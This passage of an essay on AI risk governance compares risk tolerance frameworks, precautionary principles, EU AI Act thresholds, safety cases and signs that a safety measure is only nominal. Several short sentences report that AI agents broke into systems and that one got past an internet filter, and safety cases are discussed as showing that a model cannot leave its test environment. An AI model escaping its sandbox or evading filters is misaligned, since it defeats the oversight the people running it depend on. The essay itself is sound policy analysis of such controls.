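As uncertainty grows, HSE's framework shifts towards stricter measures, especially if the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. It also lets officials give more weight to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. That is the right direction for AI, but the framework doesn't specify how far to go.

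### Cost–benefit analysis and precaution

Cost–benefit analysis would accept a large risk in return for a large enough benefit. Suppose a technology brings the world £2 trillion a year but carries a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of human extinction. That risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about £1.07 trillion at HSE's value for a life, so the technology passes. Many people would find this monstrous. HSE itself objects that the method sets no upper limit on risk, whereas society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

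A precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes can set such a limit. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on work by John Rawls, proposed one in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have realistic outcomes that people cannot accept, so a far-fetched story isn't enough to block a vaccine. If nobody could defend the figure of 1 in 10,000, and people could live well without the extra £2 trillion, a government that followed Gardiner would reject the technology.

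The main objection is that caution can lead to catastrophe too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to precautionary principles in general, although he supports a limited one for catastrophes. A government that forbids advanced AI might leave the world without a defence against the next engineered pandemic. Gardiner's conditions deal with part of the objection, because his principle does not apply when the cautious option is itself unacceptable. However, people also disagree about whether the cautious option is acceptable. In his surgery comparison, Bostrom treats the present death rate as a disease in need of a cure, so he would deny that waiting guarantees an acceptable outcome.

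It seems best to use precaution to set a ceiling on risk and cost–benefit analysis below it, roughly as the British framework does. For extinction, the ceiling would have to be very low. Officials could not measure precisely whether a developer was under it, but they could require the developer to produce evidence and refuse permission if it was poor.

### Restrictions that block good uses

A precaution can also be too strict. Measures that hinder misuse of an AI system usually hinder some good uses too, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse–use trade-off in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They divide the measures into three groups. Capability interventions limit which systems exist or who can use them. Harm mitigation limits the damage from misuse, for instance by removing faked pornography from social media; they use the term more narrowly than the rest of this discussion does.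 Harm response punishes offenders and helps victims.

The trade-off tends to be worst for capability interventions, because they act before anyone has shown what they want to use the system for. If a company stops its model from writing about violence, it blocks novelists as well as people who write threats. The stakes can be much higher in drug discovery. Researchers used a drug discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some of which the model predicted were deadlier than the nerve agent VX, but the same kind of model helps chemists look for medicines.

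Even an accurate filter can block many more honest users than attackers. Suppose a system has a million honest users and 100 attackers, and its filter blocks 90% of the attackers but also 1% of the honest users. It then blocks 90 attackers and 10,000 honest users. That is a good tradeoff if each attacker could start an epidemic and the honest users can find help elsewhere, but it may be a bad one if those users are engineers trying to repair hospital software.

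Anderljung and Hazell normally prefer the later, more targeted measures. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the possible harm is especially severe, when other measures don't work well enough alone, and when developers can aim the restriction at misuse. For example, a company might watch for accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous material and limit only those. Anderljung and Hazell expect the case for restrictions to grow as AI becomes more capable.

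The British test would handle this trade-off badly unless it were changed. HSE's checklist lets a company count only the costs that it bears itself, so the loss to a chemist who can't use the model would not count. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* does make one relevant adjustment. If a measure transfers risk to other people, the company must subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits. That would cover the hospital whose engineers the filter turned away, but not the novelist.

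### Where AI rules set the bar

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run power grids. Once it takes effect, providers will have to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, until it "is judged to be acceptable". They must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control what they cannot remove. The article contains no figure like HSE's 1 in 10,000. It also doesn't specify who judges, though in practice the provider does so first and the authorities may disagree later.

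Article 55 has no such figure either, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) fills part of the gap. A company that signs this voluntary code must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The company writes the criteria itself, but it must justify them, allow a safety margin, and continue developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU's rules and a California law, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

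Companies mostly base their thresholds on capability. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three company policies it compared included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. This threshold defines when OpenAI has to add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterward.

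OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

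A shared measure would be useful, since OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards. But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, depends on the text testers choose, and a model that predicts well is not necessarily dangerous. The proposal does not specify any threshold values or who would enforce them.

### Safety cases

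A developer can also argue directly that its system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations. The top claim might be that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence, for example that the model cannot leave its test environment and that staff would stop it in time if it did.

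*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases, and it takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case can therefore show that a system meets a standard of acceptable risk, but it cannot replace that standard.

Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger and become a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

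On 28 September 2026, after break-ins by its agents, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability is harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor.

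Parts of the plan address the Nimrod problem. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the review. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alarm in time.

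The individual veto is a good feature. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 88% of the time, while a majority would notice it only 50% of the time. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and face the same commercial pressure, so their mistakes may not be independent.

The September guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

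### Signs that a measure is nominal

Some measures exist mainly on paper. Four signs are good reasons for suspicion:

- Nobody has stated which threat the measure is meant to reduce.
- Nobody has measured its effect.
- Nobody has to do anything if it fails. For example, GovAI notes that Anthropic's safety roadmap sets goals that the company calls "no hard commitments".
- The threshold moves once somebody reaches it.

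None of these is proof, because a developer may have no good way to measure protection against a rare disaster, and a regulator may have sound reasons for moving a threshold, as the NIH did when it relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. It helps to ask whether the developer would have accepted the same reasons before its model reached the threshold.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a useful case. The threat was clear from the start because OpenAI's Critical level describes the attacks a model could carry out. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, though it could have avoided the label by redefining the level.

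The 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its Astra work and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions cost money, which is decent evidence that the framework influenced the company's decisions. However, OpenAI was introducing the stricter security during Astra's development, so it already had a Critical model while it was still working out what one required.

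The evidence on how well the safeguards work is weaker. An agent still got past one of OpenAI's internet filters on 20 September. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has rebuilt its research systems, and it now has its strongest models continually try to break out of them. These tests can find weaknesses, but they can't measure how much the safeguards lower the chance of a catastrophe.

The sign to watch for is a threshold that changes as models approach it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The changes announced then all made the framework stricter, including more monitoring and tougher safeguards during training. Readers of the new version should check whether it still requires a halt when a Critical model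 lacks adequate safeguards. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have kept the old threshold only until it became difficult to follow.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group may review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees such judgements. Yet OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". It made a similar point in November 2026, writing that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

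Requiring everyone to consent to a risk is impractical. If even one person in a million refused, 8,000 people worldwide would be refusing. A unanimity rule would have blocked the use of electricity, and it would let one person deny a treatment to millions of patients. Most societies instead let an elected government or its regulators accept small risks on people's behalf, within limits that protect each individual.

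This worked reasonably well for Canvey Island. Residents could vote, Parliament discussed the reports in public, and the ministers who accepted the risk did not own the plants. HSE also thinks the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks, although some people in the nuclear debate had argued that discussing them only provokes objections.

No government has the standing to accept a risk of extinction from AI on everyone's behalf. The American government could approve a system that endangers people in Nigeria and Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. An international agreement could give their governments a voice, but many governments don't represent their own people well, and future generations have no vote anywhere. The lack of an institution that represents everyone at risk is a reason to set a stricter ceiling on the risk, and it doesn't justify leaving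 the decision to the developer.

A company should be free to stop its own project because it considers the risk too high, since stopping rarely endangers anyone else and the company bears most of the cost. But it should not make the final decision on whether a risk to everyone is low enough, because it profits from approval. An independent regulator could decide this under a limit set by law, publish its reasons and approve a system only for a fixed period, so that the developer would have to make its case again as the evidence changed.
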